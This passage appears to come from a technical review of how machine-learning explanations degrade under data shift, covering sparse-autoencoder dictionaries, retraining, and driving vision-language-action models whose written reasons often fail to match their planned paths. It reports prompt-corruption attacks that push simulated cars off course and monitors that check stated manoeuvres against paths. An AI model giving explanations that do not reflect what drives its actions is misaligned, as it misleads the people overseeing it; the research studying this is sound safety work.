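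The encoder can also misread new combinations of features because it learns which ones usually occur together, according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). If spray and tail lamps nearly always appeared together in the training images, the encoder could misread tail lamps without spray on a dry night. The main fault in those experiments was still the dictionary. When the researchers kept its directions and recalculated the best strengths for each input, the errors remained.

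People can also choose the wrong features to look at. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found features in the language model Gemma 2 that recognised answerable questions across several datasets, but the standard search did not select them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a feature may not activate on unfamiliar images and still be a poor detector of its own concept. If a "pedestrian" feature does not activate at night, this is therefore weak evidence that the network has found no pedestrian.

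### Adapting the dictionary

In May 2026, Lim and colleagues published a way to adapt a dictionary without retraining it. They take about 2,000 unlabelled activity patterns and estimate the directions the network uses most under the new conditions. They then rotate the dictionary onto those directions, choosing the rotation that changes it least. Finally, they refit the decoder to the new activity and penalise directions that drift away again. The encoder stays the same, so each input activates the same features at the same strengths as before.

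Lim and colleagues tested language models under three kinds of shift: newer web pages, financial filings, and prompts that tend to produce false statements. They removed the 32 strongest features and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell. They normalised this fall to give a causal score, which is higher when the features matter more. For a transcoder on the small model GPT-2, adaptation raised the causal score from 1.02 to 1.49 on web pages, from 1.03 to 1.62 on filings and from 0.74 to 0.96 on the misleading prompts. Adaptation took half a second, whereas training a new transcoder took about 39 minutes and lowered the causal score on the misleading prompts to 0.53. On the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, adapting a sparse autoencoder raised the causal score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

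One result weakens the geometric account. On the misleading prompts, rotation alone reduced the faithfulness gap from 7.63 to zero but lowered the causal score from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 but raised the score to 0.85. The full method left a gap of 1.59 and had the highest causal score. The theorem limits how much activity the dictionary loses, but a dictionary that loses little activity can still miss the features that drive the output.

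Adaptation may also change what the features mean. For a prompt whose next word was "American", the same three features, at the same strengths, pointed away from nationality words before adaptation and towards them afterwards. Engineers who had named a feature "tail lamps" before adaptation would have to check the name again.

In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) prepare a dictionary of features for data shift during training. Their explainer for time series, such as electricity data, combines known features in new ways, generates the corresponding signal and learns to recover the same features from it. When they moved it from one electricity dataset to another, its score for finding the important time steps fell by 13%, from 0.741 to 0.641. The change in the model's output when they removed the relevant features hardly fell, from 2.12 to 2.09, so how much the explanations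 appear to degrade depends heavily on the measure.

### A feature that still fires but matters less

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) distinguished what a feature detects from what it causes. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a key to", where the answer is Mary. A sparse autoencoder trained on 2,000 such sentences contained features that responded when a particular name was the answer. Munigety then reworded the sentences to begin with "After" and use the form "it was Tom who handed".

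Each feature still perfectly separated sentences whose answer was its name from other sentences. But removing a feature now lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 before. For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The model still solved the task, and the part of the network that contributed most to the answer had almost the same effect as before (0.96 compared with 1.02), so the model's method seems not to have changed. The weaker effects probably came from the explainer, whose features now captured less of what produced the answer.

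The experiment covers one small model and one task. Even with the original wording, the model got 98% of the answers right after Munigety removed 15 of these features together. Still, the experiment suggests that engineers who test a "tail lamps" feature by switching that feature off on dry days need to repeat the test on wet nights.

### Retraining on later data

So far, only the inputs have changed, but engineers also update networks in service. An explanation that someone has acted on may then no longer apply. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) give the example of a rejected loan applicant who is told that a low salary was the main reason, earns more, and then faces a retrained model that relies mostly on credit history.

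The researchers trained networks on tables of data, retrained them from the same random starting weights on slightly different data, and compared the five most important features for each case. For life expectancy, the original data ended before 2012 and the new data included later years. For loans, they added a little random noise to the data. A feature counted as kept if it stayed in the top five and its effect had the same direction.

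| Explainer | Life expectancy: features kept | Life expectancy: identical top five | Loans: features kept | Loans: identical top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 61% | 3% | 55% | 1% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| LIME | 59% | 6% | 66% | 7% |
| Kernel SHAP | 61% | 5% | 70% | 9% |

With every explainer except SmoothGrad, fewer than one case in ten kept the same five features. LIME and Kernel SHAP sample at random, so some of the change in their features would occur even without retraining. SmoothGrad's averaging makes it less sensitive to small differences between networks, but that does not mean it picks the right features.

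Meyer and colleagues also derived what limits the change. If a network with weights *θ*₁ is trained further on new data and ends with weights *θ*₂, then under simplifying assumptions

‖*θ*₂ − *θ*₁‖ ≤ √(*Ld*/*γ*) + *C*.

Here *d* is the distance between the two datasets, *L* is the first network's sensitivity to its input, *γ* is the strength of weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), and *C* is a small constant. The change in the gradients is at most the change in the weights multiplied by a factor that grows with the curvature of the activation functions. In the life expectancy data, stronger weight decay reduced the average change in gradients after retraining from 0.295 to 0.003. Weight decay also tends to shrink the gradients, which exaggerates this improvement, but the lists of top features became more stable too.

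### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Explanations can differ between models even if the data stay the same, because many models can fit the data about equally well in different ways. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured it on 2,131 real driving scenes. They described each scene by relations between road users, such as "close" or "far", and trained models to link the car's action, such as steering left slowly, to the object that caused it. Models of the same type differed only in the random choices made during training.

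All 100 of their decision-tree models performed within 2% of each other. Of 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together, they kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. They then ranked the features with SHAP and measured how closely the models' rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). The tree models averaged 0.32 and the neural networks 0.07. For scenes where the models picked the right object, the averages were 0.40 and 0.14. The tree models' rankings matched more closely for the few most important features, so part of the disagreement concerns features that hardly affect the output.

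Spieker and colleagues suggest two reasons. A scene may contain several equally good clues, such as a pedestrian on a crossing and a ball rolling into the road, or a large network may have many internal routes to the same answer. They cannot tell from their data which is right. In either case, each explanation could be faithful to its own model, but none would be the single correct explanation of the scene.

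Heatmaps can change after a software update even if the new data isn't the cause, because retraining a network with a different random seed can also change them. Suppose that engineers retrain the braking network on winter data and its heatmaps move from the lorry's outline to its lamps. Before attributing this to the winter data, they need to retrain the network several times on the old data with different seeds and measure how far the heatmaps move.

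## Written explanations from driving models under degraded cameras

Unlike a heatmap or a learned dictionary, a vision-language-action model's (VLA's) written explanation comes from the same run that produces the driving path. When fog or sensor noise changes the explanation, the path may change with it. Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about what a change in the explanation means.

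### How a VLA produces a sentence and a path

Most of this research uses Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from the chip company NVIDIA. The input *x* consists of images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes, the model then works in two stages:

1. A vision-language model writes a short explanation *c*, word by word, that links a driving decision to its causes, such as "Slow down because the lorry ahead is braking".
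2. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which the software converts into a path *a*. In each of its layers, the action expert has access to the internal states that the first network stored while processing the input and writing the sentence.

The model draws the sentence *c* from *p*(*c* | *x*) and then the path *a* from *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*). Because the second distribution also includes *x*, the action expert can compute the path from the images without using the sentence. The sentence might influence the path, or the images might determine the two separately. The path might also depend on there being some text in the usual place, whatever its content.

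Other models connect their reasoning to their planned path differently. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. AutoVLA writes its path as further symbols in the same sequence as its reasoning, while ORION condenses its reasoning into a single "planning token" for a separate planner.

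Training also affects the connection between a model's written reasons and its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training a model to imitate example sentences and paths, then using reinforcement learning to reward agreement between its reasons and actions. According to Manalu and colleagues, however, the R1 model they tested had only the imitation stage, while its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, had both.

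### Noise, darkness and fog

In *Lost in Fog* (May 2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj reported how Alpamayo R1 behaves when its cameras degrade. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, once with clean images and once under each of eight conditions, applying the same fault to all cameras. Light fog represented visibility of about 500 m, and heavy fog about 100 m. The model's path has 64 waypoints over the next 6.4 seconds.

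The written explanation changed in 34% of the 15,968 pairs of clean and degraded runs, counting even a single different word as a change. The two paths in a pair differed by an average of 21.8 m (median 15.4 m) when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 m (median 2.2 m) when it stayed the same.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated a changed sentence as an alarm and a path deviation of more than 5 m as the event it should catch. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of smaller deviations that came with a changed sentence:

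| Condition | Sentences changed | Deviations over 5 m | Large deviations caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise (σ = 10) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
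| Noise, σ = 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe noise (σ = 70) | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

The alarm did best in mild noise and light fog, the conditions an approved domain is most likely to include, but even there it missed more than a fifth of the large deviations. In severe noise it missed more than a third of them and went off in more than a quarter of the cases without a large deviation. When it went off in severe noise, it was right 85% of the time, but an alarm that always went off would have been right 71% of the time.

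The written explanations did not indicate that the images had become worse. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" were used just as confidently for corrupted images as for clean ones. In one scene, the explanation for the clean image was to keep a distance from the vehicle directly ahead. For the degraded image, it was to keep the lane because "no critical agent needs attention", and the path left out the necessary braking. The explanation and the path were both wrong, and a driver who could not see the road would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. The researchers suspect that in severe noise the language part falls back on common phrases, while the path comes more directly from the damaged images, but they did not test this.

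*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the DriveBench benchmark, examined models' answers to driving questions when images were degraded or missing. A missing image is the extreme case, because the answer cannot be based on what the camera recorded, even if it sounds sensible. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) lists the study among those that found the reasoning of driving models often ungrounded or only weakly connected to the path.

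### How large is a large deviation?

A deviation of 21.8 m sounds like a crash, but the figure depends on how one adds up the waypoints. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define it as the norm of the difference between the two paths. If that is one norm over all 64 waypoints, then

*D* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₆₄²),

where *dₜ* is the distance between the two paths at waypoint *t*. *D* is then eight times the typical (root-mean-square) distance per waypoint. The 5 m threshold corresponds to about 0.6 m per waypoint, and 21.8 m to about 2.7 m.

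The study's other figures support this reading. The clean paths were on average 2.00 m per waypoint from the path the recorded car took, and the degraded paths 2.10 m. The clean and degraded paths can therefore be at most about 4.1 m apart per waypoint on average. The deviation averages 10.2 m over all pairs, so it cannot be an average distance per waypoint.

If two paths drift apart steadily and *D* is 5 m, they end about 1.1 m apart. A sideways gap of that size could take a car over the lane marking. If the gap is along the road, a car travelling at 100 km/h reaches the same spot 0.04 seconds earlier or later. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that deviations above 5 m can carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed, but this does not follow if *D* is a single norm.

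A deviation also doesn't necessarily make the path worse. In the dark condition, more than half of the paths moved by over 5 m, but the average distance from the recorded path rose by only 0.05 m, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Even in severe noise, it rose from 2.00 m to 2.30 m. Many of the new paths were therefore about as good as the old ones, so the alarm mostly detects that the model has produced a different path, which may be no more dangerous.

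Some types of scene differed from the average. The model was most accurate when following another vehicle, with an error of 1.75 m on clean images, but severe noise increased that error by 0.34 m. In overtaking scenes, severe noise increased the error by only 0.14 m, although these scenes had the highest rate of changed sentences (58.2%) among the common types of scene.

### Could chance produce the gap?

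Alpamayo R1 chooses its words partly at random and starts each path from random noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed to 42 before every run, so the same input always gives the same output, but the clean and degraded paths may still start from different noise. If the software draws the random numbers for the words and the path from one stream, a sentence of a different length uses a different number of them, and the path then starts from different noise. The path would then change along with the sentence even if neither the new words nor the degraded image influenced the path.

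The paper does not describe how the software draws these numbers. Running the same clean images with several seeds would show how much the paths vary by chance alone, but the paper reports no such baseline.

Some of the results are consistent with chance. The error barely rises, as expected if the new paths were other draws from much the same set. When the sentence changes, the path also deviates by a similar distance however bad the images are. The published figures imply about 23 m in severe noise and an average of about 21 m in the other seven conditions. However, the same pattern would appear if the sentence influenced the path, because a different sentence would then change the path however slight the fault that caused it.

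Chance can't explain all of the differences. When the sentence stayed the same in severe noise, the paths still differed by 8.6 m on average, twice the average across all conditions, so the image damage itself changed the paths. Few of the changed sentences were harmless rewordings, since 98.9% contained a different action or object. Those changes could still be due to chance, because random sampling can also change which object is mentioned.

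Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report a correlation of 0.99 across the eight conditions between the share of changed sentences and the average deviation. This adds little, because if a changed sentence always comes with a deviation of about 22 m and an unchanged one with much less, conditions with more changed sentences must have larger average deviations.

The paper's test of six image filters is also inconsistent with its main results. The filters, such as blurring and JPEG compression, might have removed the noise before the images reached the model, but none helped significantly. Without a filter, the deviations in four conditions were between 21.1 m and 23.7 m. Even if the other four conditions had caused no deviation, the average over all eight would be 11.0 m, more than the 10.2 m in the main results. The filter test must therefore have used a different selection of scenes or a different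 calculation, and the paper does not explain which.

Even if the gap is real, a car could not use this alarm as it stands. The alarm compares the sentence for a foggy image with the sentence for the same image without fog, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest two substitutes. One compares the sentences for consecutive frames, and the other trains a small classifier that uses the sentence to predict large deviations. They have tested neither, and comparing frames would need its own noise floor, because random word choice can change the sentence even in clear weather.

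### Editing the reasons

To find out whether a path depends on a sentence, one can change the sentence and leave the images alone. Manalu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with AutoVLA, ORION and both Alpamayo models. They replaced each model's reasoning with an edited version and let the model produce a new path. The edits were:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
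- swapping in the decision from another scene
- rewriting the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left"
- negating the decision with a fixed template

Any new wording might disturb a path slightly. They therefore also gave each model a paraphrase with the same meaning, and subtracted the movement that the paraphrase caused:

effect of an edit = (path change after the edit) − (path change after the paraphrase).

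This control is what the fog study lacks. Each comparison used the same scene and seed, and the researchers repeated most experiments with three seeds. For scale, they also blanked the cameras completely. The effects, in metres per waypoint, were:

| Model and test scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
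| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with the wrong content. An instruction to do the opposite had no more effect on ORION than a paraphrase. Alpamayo R1 reacted clearly to a rewritten decision but hardly to a swapped or negated one. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to the content of the text, but the strongest text edit moved its path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

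That comparison may understate the influence of the text in practice, because a blind car is an extreme reference and half a metre per waypoint can decide whether a car brakes. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models in a driving simulator and called the text of Alpamayo 1.5 "strongly causal". On an empty road, a false sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 m. With the false sentence in place at every step, the shortfall grew to 20.1 m after 5.9 seconds. The effects on Alpamayo R1 were three to five times weaker.

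Nguyen and colleagues used a stricter control than a paraphrase. When they fed a model's own sentence back in through the same procedure, the predicted path did not change at all. But the simulated images were unlike anything in Alpamayo's training data, so the models probably relied more on text than they would on a real road. The researchers therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

Tests on ORION confirmed that the content of the explanation hardly matters. A genuine explanation that accompanied braking shortened the planned distance by 0.437 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 m. An engineer who saw only that ORION's path depends on its text could wrongly conclude that the model follows the stated reasons.

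### Removing the objects that the model names

Manalu and colleagues also kept the sentence unchanged and altered the scene. They erased objects that the model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image, along with their shadows and reflections. They checked the results by eye and discarded scenes in which traces remained, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They did not run this test on ORION.

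The new sentences no longer referred to the missing objects as present, which is good evidence that the models had detected the objects they named. But the paths did not always follow the new sentences. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason to move right. Without the truck, it gave another vehicle as its reason to move left, but the path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the test shows only that such cases exist.

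It is also easier for a model to name an object that is present than to name the one that affects its own car. At a green light, a pedestrian on the pavement and a parked car may be in view, but only the light determines what the model's car does. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which parts of a scene affect the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly did not produce more accurate paths for the altered scenes.

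### Stated and driven directions

In a simpler test, Manalu and colleagues took the unedited outputs containing a written plan to move left or right and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched the plan in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM. The paths matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo R1, about as often as expected by chance.

AutoVLA therefore did best on this test, although its path barely changed when the researchers swapped or negated its decision. These results are compatible because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction and the images determine both the sentence and the path, the two will agree without one causing the other. Nguyen and colleagues found the same with ORION, whose text matched its actions best of the three models in their study even though the meaning of the text did not influence those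 actions.

The low figure for Alpamayo may partly reflect how the test defines left and right. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described a small move to the left to avoid a rubbish bin. The lane curved to the right, so the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. Within the lane, however, the car moved left as described, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. Manalu and colleagues used the sideways position of the last waypoint and mention no correction for bends. A bend can easily cause this measure to misjudge a small move within a lane, but not a full turn at a junction.

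Annotators who could see the road judged that sentences and paths agreed more often. Yu and colleagues collected 150 sentences with their paths from Alpamayo 1.5 and first set aside 50 sentences that were wrong about the scene, unsafe or illogical. Of the remaining 100 paths, 74 matched their sentences. These include easy cases such as staying in lane, so they do not directly contradict the 71 of 155, but they suggest that the coin-toss result is too pessimistic.

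### How far both studies can hold

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the sentence and the path change together, while Manalu and colleagues found that changing the sentence alone moves the path only a little. Both findings can be true if the damaged image affects the sentence and the path separately. A changed sentence would then be a useful sign of trouble even though it does not cause it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this possibility and describe their result as a correlation.

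The effect sizes also suggest that the meaning of the new sentence probably accounts for only a small part of the difference in path, and the rest would have to come from the image or from chance. On Alpamayo R1, the model in the fog study, the most effective edit moved the path 0.48 m per waypoint more than a paraphrase did. In the fog study, a changed sentence came with a typical difference of about 2.7 m per waypoint. The two measures are not identical, and only the fog study used degraded images.

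Priyadershi and Frtunikj also present evidence that the text affects the model's path. When they stopped the text after a single word fragment, the average error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. It rose in every condition, and lane changes were affected most. But cutting off the text puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and AutoVLA and ORION show that a path can depend on the presence of text without depending on its meaning. The result therefore supports keeping the text to improve driving, but it doesn't show whether the text explains the driving.

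The two studies conflict over what an engineer can conclude from an unchanged or sensible explanation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call consistent explanations a proxy for safe planning, but their alarm missed 35% of the large deviations overall, and in the edited scenes the explanation could change while the path stayed the same. Neither study edited the reasons while the cameras were degraded, so nobody knows whether Alpamayo relies more on its text in fog, where the images contain less information.

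### Corrupted instructions

If the image is the common cause of changes in the sentence and the path, the link between them should weaken when the fault lies elsewhere. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) left the images intact and corrupted the text prompt given to the Alpamayo models. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and altered single characters, as a poor speech recogniser might.

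Trying many corruptions per scene changed the meaning of the first Alpamayo model's reasoning in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on which part of the reasoning was targeted, and made its path clearly worse in 34%. For Alpamayo 1.5, the reasoning changed meaning in 42% to 63% of cases and the path became clearly worse in 12%. Across scenes, large changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with large changes in the path. An alarm based on changed sentences would therefore do much worse with these corruptions than in fog.

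In simulated driving with one random corruption at each step, the attacks pushed the car off its normal course in 72% of runs for the older model and 48% for the newer one. A simple filter that restores normal spelling and spacing greatly reduced the attacks' success, but it does nothing against a manipulated image or a correctly spelled but misleading instruction.

### Comparing the sentence with the path

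A car can compare its written explanation with its planned path without a clean image. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that does this for Alpamayo 1.5. It measures the planned path relative to the lane on a detailed map, then uses a language model to check whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. With the best language model they tried, the monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches among the 100 sound explanations and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching cases. Without the lane measurements, the same language model found 18 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 matching cases, often because it misclassified a bend as a lane change.

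Annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. The monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. Three alarms that did not use the text caught between zero and four of the nine unsafe paths. There were too few unsafe paths to measure these differences precisely.

The main weakness is that a dangerous path can still match its sentence. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched. If fog hides a lorry, the model may write that the road is clear and plan to drive on, and the monitor will detect no mismatch. The evaluation also excluded the third of sentences that were already unsound, which a car cannot filter out by itself. Most of those misdescribed the scene. Sentences about staying in lane were sound in 61 of 75 cases, compared with only 16 of 42 for sentences about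 changing lanes.

### Training for agreement

Developers can also train a model so that its reasons and actions agree. Rewarding only good driving does not reliably achieve this. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

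They then trained a planner of their own with an extra reward. Its reasoning has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. A second model, which they call Pinocchio, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
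- whether the path also fits the justification

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% after training for accurate paths alone. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 m rather than 4.17 m. The language model Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged these results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's own tendencies. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a model can pass all five checks while computing its path without using the text.

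The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new planner's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of them, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reasoning and the path both responded correctly, and for the same reason, in 7.6% of scenes (about five) with the new planner and 4.6% (about three) with Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers report this as a 1.6-fold improvement.

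Zhang and colleagues tied decisions much more closely to paths by allowing only four decisions: stop, slow down, keep speed and accelerate. Each has a target, such as a final speed, and a fixed rule can identify which decision any path carries out. Existing recordings contain only one decision per scene, so a planner can learn the right path from the images alone and ignore the decision. They therefore generated paths for other decisions that were safe and legal in the same scene, and trained the planner on all of them.

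The stated decision then contradicted the planned path in 1.8% of frames on a ten-route test, compared with 83.5% for an earlier model, MindDrive, on the full set of routes. When the researchers forced a different decision on their model, the path followed it at least 99% of the time, while MindDrive's path did so 27% to 30% of the time. In a separate comparison, removing the generated paths raised contradictions from 2.0% to 25.0%. These results are the clearest evidence so far that training can make a path depend on a stated decision, but they cover only speed, and the main tests did not degrade the cameras.

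An explanation can match the model's plan and still not match what the car does. The model makes a new plan at every step, and in 52.4% of frames the car's motion over the next three seconds contradicted the stated decision. A passenger who reads "slow down" on the display would often find that it does not match the car's motion.

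## When the system and its explanation fail together

In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's fog study, a single degraded image led the driving model both to omit necessary braking and to write that nothing needed attention. How often a system and its explanation fail together depends on what the system and its explainer share.

### Shared causes

The braking system and its heatmap both depend on the same camera image. If a drop of water hides a lorry's tail lamps, the network may miss the lorry, and no heatmap can highlight lamps that the camera did not record.

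Most explainers also use the network's own internal features. If the shadow of a bridge produces the same internal activity as a vehicle, a learned dictionary lists the feature "vehicle", and the explanation repeats the network's mistake. Masking explainers rely on the network's scores for altered images, so errors in those scores carry over into the explanation. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a classifier that shifts towards "healthy" when irrelevant parts of a scan are covered, even though the tumour stays visible. LIME or SHAP could then treat those irrelevant parts as evidence of disease.

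Gaps in the training data can also affect both. If the recordings contain few wet nights, the network learns little about them, and so does a dictionary or image generator fitted to the same recordings. Finally, some scenes are hard for any method, even one that shares no data or components with the network. An image of a grey lorry in spray at night, for example, contains little usable information.

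### The joint failure rate

Software engineers met the problem of hard cases in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write several versions of a critical program in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined *θ*(*x*) as the proportion of all programs that teams might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen independently both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

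E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even teams that never communicate will write programs that tend to fail together.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard. The joint failure rate is then

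E[*θ*ᴬ*θ*ᴮ] = E[*θ*ᴬ] E[*θ*ᴮ] + Cov(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both the system and its explanation. It can also be negative, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the two failed independently.

For the braking system, let A be the system being wrong and B its explanation being misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two are independent within each slice:

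| | Share of use | System wrong | Explanation misleading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear conditions | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Wet nights | 10% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| All driving | 100% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 0.82% |

Multiplying the two average failure rates gives 2.9% × 5.8% = 0.17%. The true rate of joint failure is 0.82%, almost five times as high, and the difference is the covariance. With two slices, the covariance is the product of their shares and the two differences in failure rate between them: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.38 = 0.65%. In 10,000 cases, there are about 82 joint failures instead of 17, and 80 of them happen on wet nights.

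Wet nights make up 10% of use but 69% of system errors. As a result, when the system is wrong and the driver needs the explanation, it is misleading 28% of the time, compared with 5.8% across all cases. A different explainer could have the same 5.8% average but mislead in 6.2% of clear cases and 2% of wet ones. Joint failures would then fall to about 0.10% of all cases, so the explainer with the best average is not necessarily the safest.

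Dividing the domain into slices captures differences between slices but not within them. Suppose that half of the wet-night cases have spray on the lens, and that in those cases the system is wrong 35% of the time and the explanation is misleading 70% of the time. In the other half, the rates are 5% and 10%. The wet-night averages are still 20% and 40%, but joint failures across all driving rise to 1.27%, and 44% of system errors now come with a misleading explanation.

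The formula also assumes that the two failures are independent for a given input. This is reasonable for programs from separate teams, but less so for an explainer that reads the network's own activity. Engineers therefore need to count joint failures directly instead of calculating them from the slice averages.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million tests, every version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.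 One shared mistake was to forget one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. It caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

Redundancy still helped. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), notes that groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

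### Randomised models

Measuring joint failures requires knowing when an explanation is misleading. The random-weights check offers one way to create such cases.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised a trained network in stages, from the output back to the input. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed as the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced nearly the same heatmaps even when the whole network was random. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the signs of the scores had become unrelated to the originals.

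"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanations of networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, so the heatmap looked sensible even though the network had learned nothing useful.

Later work showed that these results depend on more than the explainer. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the failure of integrated gradients to the factor *xᵢ* − *bᵢ*, which copies the image's outlines into the heatmap whatever the weights are. Without this factor, the heatmaps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. On a text classifier, the explanations changed once the first layer was randomised, with or without the factor.

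*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check this time. It marked the relevant object in trained networks and produced a visibly different heatmap for a network with random weights. A result from one network and task may not carry over to another, so engineers need to repeat the check on their own system. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the check to detectors like the one in the braking system.

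An explainer that passes responds to the network's weights, but it may still mislead when a properly trained network makes a mistake.

### Planted faults and hidden cues

Deployed networks are more likely to have learned a wrong cue than to have random weights. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in networks that distinguish birds from dogs. To create one of these faults, they placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them, and the heatmaps correctly marked the background.

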